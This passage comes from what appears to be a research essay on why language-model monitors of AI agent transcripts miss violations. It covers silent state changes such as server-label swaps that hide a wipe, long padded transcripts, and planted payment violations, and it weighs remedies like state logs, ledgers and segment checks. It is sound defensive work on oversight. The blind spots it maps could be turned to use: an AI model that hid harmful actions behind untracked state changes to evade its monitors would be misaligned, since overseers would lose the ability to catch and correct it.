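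A model can still lose track of the state when all the updates are in view. *WMIP* (2026) tested 18 models on lists of updates that stayed visible in the prompt. When the models didn't write out steps, their accuracy fell as the lists got longer. Splitting the state doesn't help with the servers either, because the server that receives the "staging" label in a swap may already have changed labels many times.

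The objection is stronger when the transcript also includes results. Han and colleagues come closest to testing this. They had six models review an agent's planned actions before it carried them out, in batches of one to eight. Each batch ended in either an error or the correct action. On customer-service tasks for an online shop, Llama-3.3-70B's $J$ was 0.602 for batches of two and 0.035 for batches of eight, where it rejected 94% of the correct plans. When the researchers added the results that the earlier actions would have produced, $J$ for batches of eight rose to 0.490 and false rejections fell to 29%. Adding meaningless padding instead had no such effect. But there were only 31 correct plans, and in a second set of tasks, adding the results removed only 38% of the rise in false rejections.

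This experiment shows that monitors need results, but not that they are bad at working them out. Without the results, the monitors often lacked information that no amount of computation could have supplied. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a way to separate the two problems. Let TV be the total variation distance between the transcripts of harmful and harmless runs, which is 1 if they never overlap. Xu notes that no monitor's $J$ can exceed TV. If $\text{TV}_H$ is the best $J$ that any monitor of a certain kind $H$ can reach, then Xu's result amounts to

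$$1 - J = (1 - \text{TV}) + (\text{TV} - \text{TV}_H) + (\text{TV}_H - J)$$

The first term is the loss from information missing from the transcript. The second is the loss from information that no monitor of that kind can extract, and the third is the loss from information that this particular monitor fails to use.

In the server example, the starting labels and the 40 commands determine the answer, so the first term is zero. If the agent applied random rearrangements of all five labels and the log were long enough, the second term would be close to 1 for one-pass monitors, assuming TC0 ≠ NC1. Nobody has proved that the second term is above zero for 40 swaps. As far as anyone knows, a failure at that length would come mostly from the third term, and better training might remove it.

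Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested a case where the information was complete but the current state was not written down. Their agents had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Occasionally, a background job reported that it had switched a file's lock status, but not whether the file was now locked or unlocked. The starting state and full history stayed in the prompt.

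When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete files broke a lock, compared with about 2% when it reasoned before each action. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were 15.2% without reasoning and 3.4% to 4.8% with it. An episode had at most three of these announcements, so the models almost certainly had enough depth to track them. The models were choosing their own actions rather than judging another agent's, but a monitor would have to work out the same locks to recognise a violation.

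Printing the state may not fully solve the problem. Mouseli and Moayedi also gave models an accurate table of every file's lock and location instead of letting them reason. The table did not help as much as reasoning, so finding the state was apparently only part of the difficulty.

The objection therefore limits the prediction to stretches of a transcript where updates depend on earlier ones and no later output shows the result. Such stretches do occur, since the standard Unix command for renaming a file prints nothing when it succeeds. There seems to be no published count of how often they are long enough to matter. A sequence like the 40 silent swaps is probably unusual, because most agents look at a system before changing it, but it is not unusual for an agent to make a few silent renamings.

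### Monitors on long transcripts

Studies show that monitors get worse as transcripts get longer, but mostly for reasons other than limits on state tracking. Frontier models miss plainly dangerous commands more often when the commands are surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless activity, even though recognizing such a command doesn't require combining steps across the transcript. Reasoning before the verdict usually makes these misses less frequent but doesn't eliminate them.

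Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested seven Claude models as monitors, the newest from the 4.5 family. The monitors read transcripts of an agent that searched a user's emails and paid her debts, and rated how suspicious each transcript was from 1 to 5. The researchers lengthened the transcripts with harmless searches, some to more than 50,000 tokens, and planted one of four violations in half of them. Their main measure was the difference between the average scores of violating and harmless transcripts, which for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shrank to almost nothing in the longest transcripts. Beyond 30,000 tokens, monitors sometimes scored the harmless versions as more suspicious than the violating ones.

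State tracking does not explain this decline. The decline was sharpest for payments to a misspelled address and for large payments split into several small ones, which monitors can catch only by finding or adding up evidence. In the test that Yang and colleagues call tracking, the agent pays Olivia although a file names Jake as the person to pay. Monitors did badly on this test even in short transcripts, but catching the error takes only a chain of two lookups, because no later update changes who should receive the money.

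Yang and colleagues then divided the work between two models. The first extracted relevant facts into a ledger, and the second judged only the ledger. In the longest transcripts, the difference in scores rose above 1.5 for most violations, though the weakest model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gained little on the harder ones. Some of the benefit may have come from the instructions, because each ledger prompt targeted one type of violation. In Xu's experiments, telling nine monitors what to check raised their average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8% on leaks that a 20-line program could detect perfectly.

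In Han and colleagues' tests, short batches kept their advantage over long ones whether the models' written reasoning was on or off. This makes sense if the monitors lacked results, since reasoning cannot recover information that the transcript doesn't contain. If so, adding reasoning should help much more with the servers than with unexecuted plans.

### An experiment with servers

A direct test would generate many server logs with between 0 and 80 swaps, write each log in the three forms from the table, and pad all the versions to the same length with irrelevant commands. Each log that ends in a disaster would be paired with one that differs in a single early swap and ends harmlessly. The monitors would answer either immediately, in a single token, or after producing filler, writing out their reasoning, or running a script. The researchers would have to check that the monitors used no hidden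 reasoning in the single-token condition.

The monitors should give a verdict on the wipe in one run and name the wiped server in another, to distinguish tracking failures from judgment failures. The prediction is that $J$ for one-pass monitors falls towards zero within a few swaps when the log has only commands, and stays high when the log includes the labels. If $J$ fell equally in both versions, the cause would be the length of the text. If $J$ stayed high at 40 swaps with commands alone, the prediction would be wrong for that model.

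Testing monitors with four servers instead of five would show whether the boundary between TC0 and NC1 matters, because one pass can in principle track four objects however long the sequence is. Earlier results on soluble groups suggest that monitors would do almost as badly with four servers as with five.

Existing benchmarks could supply more realistic material. *LEAPS* (2026) includes long histories of shell commands and tests whether models can work out the final lines of code after a series of real commits. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) inserts failures, including undesirable deletions, into coding sessions and has 16 models rate their severity. Adding silent renamings before some of the deletions would make this a test of state tracking.

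### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is for the system to print what each command changed. After a swap, it could add "staging is now server 4, backup is now server 2". This turns every swap into two overwrites, and the line stays the same length however many servers there are. At 20 tokens per line, 40 swaps would add 800 tokens to the log. The system has to write this line itself, because the agent may be confused about the labels. Someone also has to modify every tool that currently prints nothing, which may be impossible for outside software.

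Written reasoning needs no changes to the tools. In Lee's room-swapping task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used about 31 reasoning tokens per swap on lists of 100. At that rate, checking 40 swaps takes about 1,200 tokens and costs roughly one cent. Qwen3.8-27B used 230 to 250 tokens per rearrangement in the related test, which comes to almost 10,000 tokens for 40 rearrangements.

Longer logs are harder to trace. With 1,000 swaps, only three of the ten models solved all five documents by reasoning alone, and Sonnet typically took more than two minutes. That delay is acceptable for an overnight review but too long for a monitor that must approve every action. A monitor told to look for anything suspicious may also never trace the labels, since nothing about the wipe looks unusual.

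Lee also tested a deterministic state log. A model read each line and extracted the swap, and a program composed the swaps. Seven models were tested at 1,000 swaps both with and without the log, and with it they all solved all five documents. With several requests running at once, Sonnet's median time fell from 136 to 10 seconds, and its average cost fell from 33 to 15 cents per document. A simple pattern-matching script did equally well without a language model, because every line had the same format.

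Free text is much harder to convert into updates. On 500 comments from software issue trackers, a specially trained model identified the recorded value 68.8% of the time, while guessing from the frequencies in the training data scored 61.0%. A single misreading can also corrupt everything after it. In one of Lee's tests, an error at event 278 of 43,687 left the state wrong until the end.

A monitor that can read the system's actual state doesn't have to reconstruct it from the log. In *OpenComputer* (2026), programs that inspected the state of applications agreed with human judges on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for a language model that reviewed the agent's actions and screenshots. Developers have to write such a program for each application, and it checks only what they thought to include. For the servers, one query just before the wipe would be enough, but the system would have to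 save the result, because a reviewer who reads the log a week later can't run that query.

The last option is to check the transcript in segments. This can work very well when each fault is visible in a single step. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model check every step of simulated customer-support runs. The model caught every fault of four types and flagged none of 100 clean runs. Short segments also make errors in the middle harder to overlook. When one of Han and colleagues' monitors checked actions in batches of eight, it caught every error in the last action but only 24% of those in the fourth.

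Checking a run in shorter segments uses more tokens. Han and colleagues estimate that each call uses about 655 tokens plus 135 per action, so reviewing 40 actions takes about 31,600 tokens one at a time and 8,700 in batches of eight. False alarms also accumulate. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly rejected one of 31 correct actions when it reviewed them singly. If that rate held and the errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in 73% of 40-action runs.

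For the servers, segments work only if each one starts with the current labels. A monitor that sees only the wipe and the last ten swaps can't tell which server the wipe affects. But passing outdated information from one segment to the next can be worse than passing none. In 75 of Mouseli and Moayedi's cases, an agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and a later event locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move the locked file in 31 of these cases when the note was still in the prompt, and in 10 when it wasn't.
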